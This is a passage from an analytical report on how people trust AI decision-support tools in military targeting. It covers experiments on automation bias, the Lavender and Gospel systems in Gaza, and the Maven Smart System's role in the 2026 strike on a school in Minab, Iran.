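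The two groups differed in many other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy. Women made up 57 per cent of the civilians and 28 per cent of the cadets. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people were familiar with chatbots. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft were just as hard to identify in 2025 as in 2022. That is true, but people's willingness to accept an algorithm's advice about them may have changed.

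A larger difference is that the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, and the matched civilians 52 per cent. People who can recognise the aircraft themselves need advice less and have more reason to overrule it. Even after the model adjusts for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice are about 60 per cent lower than the civilians'. But five rounds are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may be incomplete.

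There is also little evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice better than the civilians because they knew more about AI. The cadets scored higher on the index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but in the model the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The model included the index as a linear term, so it could have missed a relationship that rises and then falls. Something else about the cadets could explain the difference, such as practice in making decisions or the qualities that got them into West Point.

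People's stated views of AI were not much of a guide either. The cadets' overall trust score was slightly higher than the civilians', and more of them found AI exciting, but they were more doubtful that AI was more accurate than humans. The share of civilians who thought it was more accurate exceeded the share who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

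The cadets responded sensibly to the one piece of evidence they had about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told testing was still going on, while the civilians made almost no distinction. Calibrated trust requires this kind of response to test results. It did not help the cadets in this experiment because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of what they said about its testing. In a headquarters, it would help only if the testing had covered the same kind of task.

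### Proposed strikes in an Israeli experiment

Participants in the aircraft test only give a label, and nobody fires because of it. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross asked serving soldiers and others in the Israeli military about strikes. They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in real targeting, copying its interface and functions, and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 personnel.

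The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a research plan, sets out two possibilities. Personnel might defer to an AI system because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer a human analyst because they worry about the system's limits and about who would be accountable for a mistake.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias. When participants got more detailed information, the gap disappeared. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this is one study with clear limitations, but objects that legal scholars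 have long assumed, without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp an AI's targets.

The study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, describes the reluctance as algorithm aversion. That term implies that the participants were making a mistake, but a gap in approval rates does not show this by itself. If the participants correctly believed that the officers were more reliable than the system, approving fewer of the system's strikes was good judgement.

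The larger gap at high collateral damage does not settle the question either. Suppose a strike has value *V* if the intelligence is right and none if it is wrong, and that it does harm *C* to people nearby in either case. A soldier who is confident to degree *p* that the intelligence is right should approve when

*pV* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*V*.

Suppose he thinks the officers are right 90 per cent of the time and the system 80 per cent. If the harm is 30 per cent of the value, he approves strikes from both. If it is 85 per cent, he approves only the officers' strikes. His opinion of the system is the same in both cases, but it affects his decision only when the harm is high. The law does not specify how much military advantage justifies the loss of a civilian life, but anyone who wants to be surer before doing more harm will behave similarly.

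To tell whether reluctance is warranted, researchers would need strikes with a known right answer, or a human and a machine source that participants knew had the same track record. A preference for the human would then need some other justification. There might be one, because a soldier can question an intelligence officer about a doubtful report, and the officer has to answer for it afterwards.

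### What explanations do to reliance

According to the abstract, explainable AI features, which give the user reasons or details behind a recommendation, reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Reduced aversion would be good if the system's recommendations were sound, but approval rates can rise in two different ways. In the following invented example, half the recommendations are sound.

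| | Sound strikes approved | Unsound strikes approved | All strikes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explanation that informs | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Explanation that only persuades | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Both explanations raise approvals by the same amount, but only the first helps the soldier tell good recommendations from bad ones. The second just makes him more likely to agree. An experiment that records only the overall approval rate cannot distinguish these effects.

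Other research gives some reason to worry about the second kind. Kahn and colleagues cite findings that overly simple explanations, or ones that take a lot of effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The research on language models that Probasco and colleagues cite supports the same concern. According to Kahn and colleagues, the designs that best reduce automation bias get users to check the output themselves.

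An explanation, then, probably needs to contain something the user can verify. "High confidence, based on pattern of movement" gives a soldier nothing to check. If the system says it saw a particular vehicle at a particular house on Tuesday, he can look for another report from that day, and he may find that the vehicle belonged to someone else. Checking takes time, however, so an officer in a hurry may not do it.

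### When the advice made no difference

In an Australian study, AI advice seems to have had no effect. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments on whether vision AI, software that labels what a camera sees, changes ethical decisions on the battlefield. After an earlier pilot study, the team had recommended more rigorous experiments with better control of outside influences. The follow-up used choice modelling, in which participants choose between options with varying features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature counts. Participants also filled in an open-ended questionnaire straight afterwards.

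The AI's input made "no detectable difference" to their decisions, for better or worse. The researchers attribute this to people's confidence in what they could see for themselves. They warn against concluding that such tools will have no effect in real use, and point out that most researchers in the field assume people will give AI advice at least some weight. A null result can also mean that an effect was too small for the study to detect.

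The Australian participants were not necessarily wrong to trust their own eyes, since ignoring a label does no harm if it shows only what a soldier can already see. The software would be useful when it detects something he has missed, such as a rifle in a corner of the picture. But a soldier who has learned to disregard the labels may also disregard the one marking the rifle.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, reached the opposite result with another visual task. Participants had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a humanlike robot. The researchers concluded that people trusted the robot too much, which suggests that people do not always prefer their own visual judgement to a machine's advice, even when deciding whether to kill. It made no difference whether the robot was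 physically present or on a screen.

### What officers say they would trust

In a survey experiment, Paul Lushenko asked senior U.S. officers about AI for strategic decisions, which are well above the level of identifying an aircraft. The survey measured what officers say about AI rather than what they do with its advice. He used a conjoint design, which presents people with imaginary systems whose features vary at random and estimates how much each feature raises or lowers their trust. This method is good for estimating how officers weigh competing considerations, such as how much precision they would give up to have human oversight.

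According to Kahn and colleagues, this work and a survey of cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow show that some military groups trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". That fits the West Point cadets, who were enthusiastic about AI in general but doubted its accuracy.

Stated trust also depends on who would be in danger. According to a Modern War Institute article on troops and AI, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found in 2017 that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. A drone may be as accurate as a crewed aircraft in that situation, but soldiers on the ground seem to want more than accuracy. They may also want a pilot who understands that they are in trouble.

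These studies don't show how an officer would handle a recommendation at three in the morning. An officer who says that a human should check every output may check only ten when a hundred arrive.

### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments set different tasks and measured different things. Some of the disagreement comes from how easily participants could check the advice. The Australians felt able to judge for themselves and did not use the AI, whereas Holbrook and colleagues made the situation uncertain and found overtrust. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the hard rounds than in the easy ones. People seem to rely on advice more when they need it, which is reasonable, but that is also when they are least able to notice that it is wrong.

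This matters for planning staffs because a plan is harder to check than a picture. No participant in these experiments was asked to accept or reject a course of action. Students at the Marine Corps' staff college used their language model most when they worked outside their own specialty. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it fits the same pattern.

The stakes also matter, as does which mistake the participant fears more. In the Israeli experiments, a participant who was unsure could decline the strike. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Some of the participants' reluctance may therefore have been reluctance to act on doubtful information, which was stronger when the information came from a machine. A Patriot crew has no such safe choice, because the track it declines to engage may be a missile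 aimed at its own radar. A soldier who would reject a strike target proposed by an AI might therefore still accept an AI's warning of an incoming missile.

The experiments provide little direct evidence on whether time pressure causes automation bias, though it is a common explanation. The hard rounds of the aircraft test gave people 7 seconds instead of 10 to identify an aircraft, but they also hid more of it, so the hidden features alone could explain the extra 3.5 points. The test also lacked other pressures of a headquarters, such as tiredness, a queue of decisions and a superior asking why they are taking so long.

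People also learn how far to rely on a system by using it, but participants in the aircraft experiment had no chance to do so because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. Their adviser was also wrong about half the time, whereas an officer might work for months with a system that is wrong once in fifty recommendations. He would then have good reason to follow it and little practice at catching its mistakes. The cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent cannot be applied to him, and his could easily be higher, since people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate.

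The same behaviour can look like bias in one study and aversion in another, depending on the measure. Suppose an officer approves 80 per cent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 70 per cent of those that a system proposes. A study comparing the two rates would find him averse to the algorithm. But if only half the system's proposals are sound, at least 20 of every 70 he approves are unsound. A study comparing his approval rate with the system's accuracy would find that he relies on it far too much.

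The Israeli experiments could not detect over-reliance of this sort if participants were also too ready to believe the human officers. An officer can trust a machine less than he trusts his colleagues and still approve its targets too easily. The experiments' result is therefore compatible with reports like the one in Fortune (2024) that Israeli officers spent only seconds checking some AI-generated targets in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think such reports are probably wrong.

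## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The reports of approvals in seconds concern Lavender, one of two intelligence tools that became notorious during the war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas-led militants attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. Lavender deals with people, while the other tool, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), deals with buildings and other structures.

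Sir David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions, because the Israeli military had not given outsiders independent access to its system. Most of the public evidence comes from anonymous officers' accounts and the military's own statements, and the two contradict each other on important points.

### What the officers and the military say

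In *A mass assassination factory*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence described how the military chose what to bomb. They said the Gospel processes surveillance data and recommends sites, including the homes of suspected junior militants. One said superiors judged his unit by how many targets it produced.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) similarly describes the Gospel as a tool that combines data sets and suggests objects for an analyst to research. The main disagreement is over how much research analysts did after the tool made a suggestion.

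The accounts of Lavender differ more. Six intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores residents and marks suspected militants | Cross-references existing intelligence on militants |
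| Check on a junior suspect's identity | Only that the person was male | Independent examination by an analyst, then approval by an intelligence officer |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit for every junior suspect, at times 15 or 20 | A separate assessment for each strike |

In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the military denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a lecture given in February 2023, before the war, by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that his people ranked the results and set a threshold.

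He did not name the tool. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes it was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The lecture is good evidence, independent of anonymous sources, that the military had a system for scoring people. But the claims about how officers used the scores after 7 October depend almost entirely on anonymous sources. Wide press coverage adds less support than it may seem to, because articles such as Fortune's relay the +972 investigation.

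### From "Hamas operative" to a score

In earlier wars, according to the officers, the military approved killing someone at home among civilians only if he was a senior commander, and intelligence staff built the case against each person by hand. After 7 October, the military extended this approval to every member of Hamas's armed wing, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

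To apply the new policy, the software needed examples, so somebody had to decide whose records would represent "Hamas operatives" in the training data. A source who worked with Lavender's data scientists said the scientists used the term loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on those records learns to treat a civil defence worker's pattern of phone calls as a sign of militancy.

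The tool in the lecture used a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers train an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled examples, such as pictures of tanks and pictures of other things. Here they had a list of suspected militants and a much larger unlabelled population, which included both civilians and unidentified militants. The model learns what distinguishes the listed people and scores everyone else on it, so a high score means someone resembles the people on the list. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

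In a 2021 book, Unit 8200's commander gives examples of features that might raise a person's score in a system like this: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. He does not name Lavender, and whether it used these features is not publicly known. If it did, the war would have made them weaker evidence, because by late November 2023 the fighting had displaced about 1.7 million people in Gaza, and many had lost their phones or given them to relatives. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

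People also had to choose the score at which someone became a target. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when too few people reached the usual one, because their superiors were shouting for more targets. He also said that when the definition of an operative was broad, the machine started flagging police officers and civil defence staff.

Lowering the threshold marks more militants but also more civilians. The officers could not have chosen it from data alone, however much they had, because they also had to decide how many wrongly marked civilians were acceptable for each additional militant.

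### What "10 per cent error" tells us

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The military then approved wide use of the list. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of them.

That figure is much less certain than it looks. Even a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The moving threshold is a bigger problem, because B. described 37,000 as the peak and the sample may have come from a shorter, more reliable list. The following invented figures show how an average can hide the difference.

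| Score | People marked | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and above | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 70 to 79 | 17,000 | 2,700 | 16% |
| Total | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% |

An officer who lowers the threshold from 80 to 70 on a slow day adds people from the second row. The error rate that matters to his decision is their 16 per cent, rather than the average of 10. A sample drawn only from the first row would have shown an error rate of 5 per cent and would not have revealed the higher rate at lower scores.

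It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. +972 Magazine describes the test in one passage as "affiliation with Hamas", but in another it treats the 10 per cent as people outside Hamas's military wing. Somebody who worked for a Hamas ministry would count as correct under the first definition but as an error under the second. If the checkers used the first, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list may have been civilians.

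The totals are another reason for doubt. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, but according to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated Hamas's strength in Gaza at about 30,000. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, but that could explain the difference only if the system had found nearly every militant in Gaza, which is hard to believe of software that looks for resemblances in phone records. More likely, the estimate was too low, the checkers used a broad definition, or the full list contained more errors than the sample.

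As with Patriot, rare mistakes can add up to many false alarms. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.27 million other residents, its error rate among them was only about one in 600. The 10 per cent figure also does not measure how many militants the system missed.

How often strikes hit the wrong person depends on more than Lavender's error rate. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these tools into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and errors can enter at each stage. After Lavender marked someone, a tracking tool called Where's Daddy? used his phone to alert officers when he entered his family home. B. said that the most common mistake was bombing a man whose relative, the real target, had given him the phone. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too imprecise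 to establish that a particular person is in a particular place. If Lavender is right nine times in ten, tracking finds the right man in the right house nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, only 81 strikes in 100 would find a militant at home.

### The disputed twenty seconds

The 20-second figure comes from B., who said he spent about that long on each target and handled dozens a day. In that time he listened to check that the voice was a man's, since Hamas's armed wing has no women. He called himself a "stamp of approval". The strike still needed an examination of the likely civilian deaths, so the 20 seconds covered only one step of the decision. Other officers agreed that nobody required them to look at the underlying intelligence.

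The military replies that its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently, and that neither tool can be the sole basis for choosing a target. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He suggests that the military is describing how the process is supposed to work, while the officers are describing what happened in the first weeks of the war.

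Elliott supports this with the pace of the bombing. The air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were reviewing targets at a time and doubts that they could have done it properly. On his figures, each target would get about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time, which is hurried for a decision to destroy a building but about fifty times as long as 20 seconds. These strikes also came before the date the officers give for the approval of Lavender's list, so they are evidence of general haste more than of how anyone treated Lavender.

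Cox, a former U.S. military lawyer replying to Elliott, objects that lawyers do not have to review every target and often cannot in a large war. He also warns against relying on unnamed sources who may not have seen the whole process. The officers do contradict one another in places. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, whereas others said the list was approved after two weeks and came into full use some weeks later. Each may have been describing his own unit.

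Some officers probably did review some targets this quickly, despite the doubts of Kahn and colleagues. Several officers describe the same lax procedure, and the military answers mainly by citing its rules. How common it was remains unknown. The military could do much to settle this by publishing how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected.

### Over-trust or accepted error

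If B. is right, his behaviour looks like automation bias, but he does not sound like someone who thought the machine was infallible. He and his colleagues knew about the 10 per cent error rate. One said that mistakes "were treated statistically", and another that a junior militant was not worth the time to check. A shortage of time does not fully explain the brief reviews either. Reviewing sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, but an officer could have spent five minutes on each and finished in five hours.

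On this evidence, the larger failure was a policy of accepting a known rate of error. Training or better explanations may help an officer who overestimates a system, but they would do little for one who already doubts a name and whose orders do not require him to check it. The Israeli experiments that found no automation bias do not contradict the testimony, because their participants made their own decisions about strikes.

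People higher up may still have over-trusted the system. Whoever approved the list on the basis of one sample, and let officers keep relying on the 90 per cent figure after the threshold moved, trusted the system more than the test justified. B. also gave a reason for preferring the machine that had little to do with accuracy. He trusted it more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that its coldness "made it easier".

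Omand holds people responsible, arguing that if things are going wrong, the cause is bad rules of engagement and not malfunctioning machines. The rules on civilian deaths support his view. Suppose that 100 strikes on homes each kill the marked man and five civilians, and that ten of the marked men are also civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians. A perfect classifier that prevented the ten mistaken strikes would reduce the number of civilian deaths to 450. Keeping the flawed classifier but limiting strikes to homes where an average of two other people would die would reduce it to 210.

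The officers' accounts suggest that such limits restricted bombing. B. said that the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a junior suspect fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it hard to bomb a man whose whole family was at home, and that the military later raised the limit again. The military denies that it ever assessed civilian harm by category.

But commanders did not set every rule. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. Looking back, he thought it was a serious decision that nobody senior had made. The software let a junior officer put 1,200 people under surveillance for attack, which he could not have done when each case took days of work.

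If the military's account is right, an analyst verified every target, so there was neither over-trust nor a policy of accepting error. Civilian deaths would then have resulted from decisions that commanders made with properly checked intelligence. This would remove much of the blame from the software, but the decisions could still have been unlawful.

### Faster targeting and the loss of restraint

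Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, see a danger even if every target is lawful and no operator is biased. International humanitarian law permits some attacks but does not require armed forces to carry them out. In practice, forces leave many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they cannot find them all. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that the law has relied on this restraint. If software finds targets much faster, one of the practical limits disappears, and an army can come closer to using all the violence the law permits. Total destruction could then far exceed that of earlier wars, even if each strike passed a legal review.

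Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical, but the officers' accounts give it some support. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 an AI-based system produced 100 a day. Intelligence sources recalled that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value, but in 2023 it did not. An officer said that if a strike did not go ahead, he moved to the next name, because another 36,000 were waiting.

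The number of strikes grew much less than the number of potential targets. The daily rates below come from totals in +972 Magazine.

| Operation | Targets struck | Days | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The military says it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021, yet it struck fewer targets a day that year than in 2012. The rate jumped in 2023, after Hamas's attack had changed Israel's aims. On 9 October 2023 the military's spokesman said the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". So the software did not raise the rate of strikes by itself, though it may have been necessary to sustain the higher rate for weeks. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel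 is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

It is unclear whether Gaza would have suffered less destruction without these systems, as Shereshevsky acknowledges. Without them, officers under pressure to strike might have run out of targets and stopped, or they might have accepted weaker evidence or bombed whole districts. The military told the Washington Post, in a statement that The Jerusalem Post reprints, that the tools had if anything reduced harm to civilians. Even if they reduced harm in the average strike, they could have increased it over the whole war. If better intelligence halved the civilian deaths per strike while the number of strikes tripled, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

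One response Shereshevsky and Shany suggest is to presume that a strike planned with such software is illegal if the expected civilian deaths exceed a fixed number. They recognise that this might encourage the other side to hide among civilians. The officers' testimony points to a further risk, that a fixed number could replace judgement about each target. The officers described an order called "Collateral Damage 5", which authorised attacks on every target whose file predicted five civilian deaths or fewer. An officer working under that order had no reason to ask whether a particular junior militant was worth four lives, because the order already authorised the attack.

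## The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces processed their targets with the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a programme for labelling drone video. On the first day, they destroyed a school in the southern town of Minab. Pentagon investigators have examined the strike in detail and some have described their findings to reporters, but the Pentagon has not published a report.

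### From labelled video to a map of targets

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project. Manson traces much of the project to Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran its daily work. As an intelligence officer in Iraq and Afghanistan, Cukor had struggled to get even basic records of the roadside bombs killing American troops.

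Maven began with computer vision. Engineers trained models on drone video to pick out vehicles and people, and U.S. forces started using the models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google was the first big technology partner, but it left in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and Palantir took its place.

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the detections on a map along with everything else the military knows about a place. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Manson compares it to Google Earth, with white dots that give a location's coordinates and elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly. Cukor wanted this information to bypass the intelligence branch and go to the operations officers who plan strikes. That saves time, but an officer who sees only the dot may not learn how sure the analyst was.

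By 2026 all U.S. combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region, were using the system. According to Manson, it now included large language models as well as computer vision. One of the language models was Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

### One target, from camera to approval

The U.S. military calls the sequence from finding a target to striking it the "kill chain". Suppose a drone films a lorry under netting near a river. The table shows how this example would proceed through a simplified version of the kill chain.

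| Stage | What the software contributes | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks the lorry in the video | Whether the video shows a lorry |
| Fusion | Links it to a radio intercept and an old report of a missile unit | Whether all three concern the same lorry |
| Nomination | Lists it as a missile launcher and ranks it against other targets | Why it is on the list and how old each report is |
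| Strike planning | Displays the surroundings and the available weapons | Who else is nearby and whether a smaller weapon would do |
| Legal review | Displays the target's file | Whether the evidence supports a lawful attack |
| Approval | Displays the file and the recommendation | Whether the strike serves the operation's purpose |

The people at the end of this sequence are further from the evidence than those at the start. An imagery specialist has the video, while the lawyer and the commander mostly have a file that other people put together. If the lorry is listed there as a missile launcher, the lawyer may check only whether attacking a missile launcher would be lawful. Six people can then approve a strike although only one of them has seen the video of the lorry.

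A building can skip the first stage if it enters the system as an existing record in an intelligence database, with a location and a description written years earlier. Unless a reviewer asks what the building is currently used for, nobody involved in the strike will have checked.

### How much time each target gets

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirms the declaration is authentic. The military hit the first thousand targets in the first 24 hours. By the war's 32nd day, the Trump administration put the total at 11,000.

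Maven also reportedly lets about 20 people do targeting work that once took some 2,000, and raises the number of targets from 1,000 to 5,000 a day. The 5,000 must be the number of targets a staff could process, since American forces struck about 500 a day over the first four days of the war. Israel's air force had earlier announced a faster pace in Gaza, with 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, compared with 21 an hour for American forces in Iran.

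None of these figures includes the time anyone spent checking a target, but a rough calculation is possible. If *k* people each work *h* hours a day and spend a share *s* of that time checking evidence on *N* targets, each target gets

*t* = *khs* / *N*.

The table assumes 12-hour days.

| Targets a day | 20 people, checking full time | 20 people, checking a quarter of the time | One commander, full time |
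|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29 minutes | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2.9 minutes | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |

With 2,000 people, a thousand targets a day would allow 24 hours of staff time for each. These figures are illustrations, not estimates for the Iran war. The number of people who checked targets at U.S. Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign, is not public, and they could have prepared many of the targets before the war. The table does show that 20 people could examine each target seriously if there were 500 a day, but hardly if there were 5,000.

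Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product and may have overstated the speed, but he presented it as an achievement.

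Cutting the time does no harm if the software has removed only typing and copying, and Cukor's complaints about record-keeping suggest there was plenty of both. But officials told Bloomberg that the work Maven cut from hours to minutes before the Iran war included assessing how proposed targets fitted the operation's objectives, which requires judgement.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds on 28 February. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, available in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It draws on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. Most other coverage repeats this account and so adds little independent support, as with coverage that repeated +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender.

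Reports of the death toll differ. The most detailed count is in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), which cites Minab's prosecutor. In early April, the prosecutor announced a final figure of 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed survivors and rescuers, also reported at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

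Other totals are higher. In March, Democracy Now! reported more than 170 dead and called the school a girls' school, although the prosecutor later counted more boys than girls among the dead. In July, three months after the prosecutor's supposedly final count, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV still gave 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). It is unclear why the totals differ.

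The evidence that American intelligence was out of date is strong, because anyone can check part of it. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls divided the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and a label on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian article on Bloomberg's findings.

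The main American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is puzzling because images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls had been up for two years. Perhaps the images were older than reported, in which case the officials failed to obtain recent ones, or perhaps the officials misinterpreted the images and did not recognise the building as a school.

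### Did Maven nominate the school?

According to Bloomberg's sources, the site went into Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The software may have picked the site out of a large set of records, or officers may have proposed it and the software ranked it. Officers may also have proposed and ranked it themselves and used Maven to display the results.

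The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. It also cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven was generating and ranking targets for the campaign. If so, Maven could well have ranked the school as a target, but that is an inference from how officers used the system in general. In every version of events, the false description came from a database that people maintained.

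People's expectations of Maven may have mattered more than its recommendations. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why they did. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, officers made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, when the software was not checking for that problem.

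Such a mistake is weak evidence of how much the officers trusted AI in general. An officer might be sceptical of every target Maven recommends and still believe that it checks dates. To correct him, somebody would have to tell him what the software does not do. Palantir had staff with security clearances at Centcom's headquarters to keep the system running, and they could presumably have explained this.

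Other safeguards failed besides the software. The administration wanted an overwhelming first blow, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had earlier cut about 90 per cent of the staff across several teams that worked on preventing civilian harm, and had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not compulsory, though they had become routine.

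More staff would have made more checking possible. Spending ten minutes on each of the first day's 1,000 targets to compare a recent satellite image with a public map would have taken about 167 hours. Ten people could have done this in about 17 hours each, while one person would have needed two weeks of 12-hour days. The officials were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site, but a reviewer who opened Google Maps would have had a good chance of seeing the word "school".

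### What the authorities have found

A preliminary Pentagon review had concluded by early March that the United States was probably responsible. The full investigation began the same month, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The administration has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without giving evidence, and in July he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

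In a harsher finding published in September, United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this was worse than negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Attackers have to verify a target whether a person or a program proposed it, so the investigators' emphasis on verification makes it less important legally who chose the target.

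In October Pentagon officials were planning to withhold their report on the Iran school strike until after the elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. This deadline may have little effect while the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, because the 30 days start only when the report is complete. The government had still not stated the causes of the strike by 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Atlantic.

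### A correct picture with an old label

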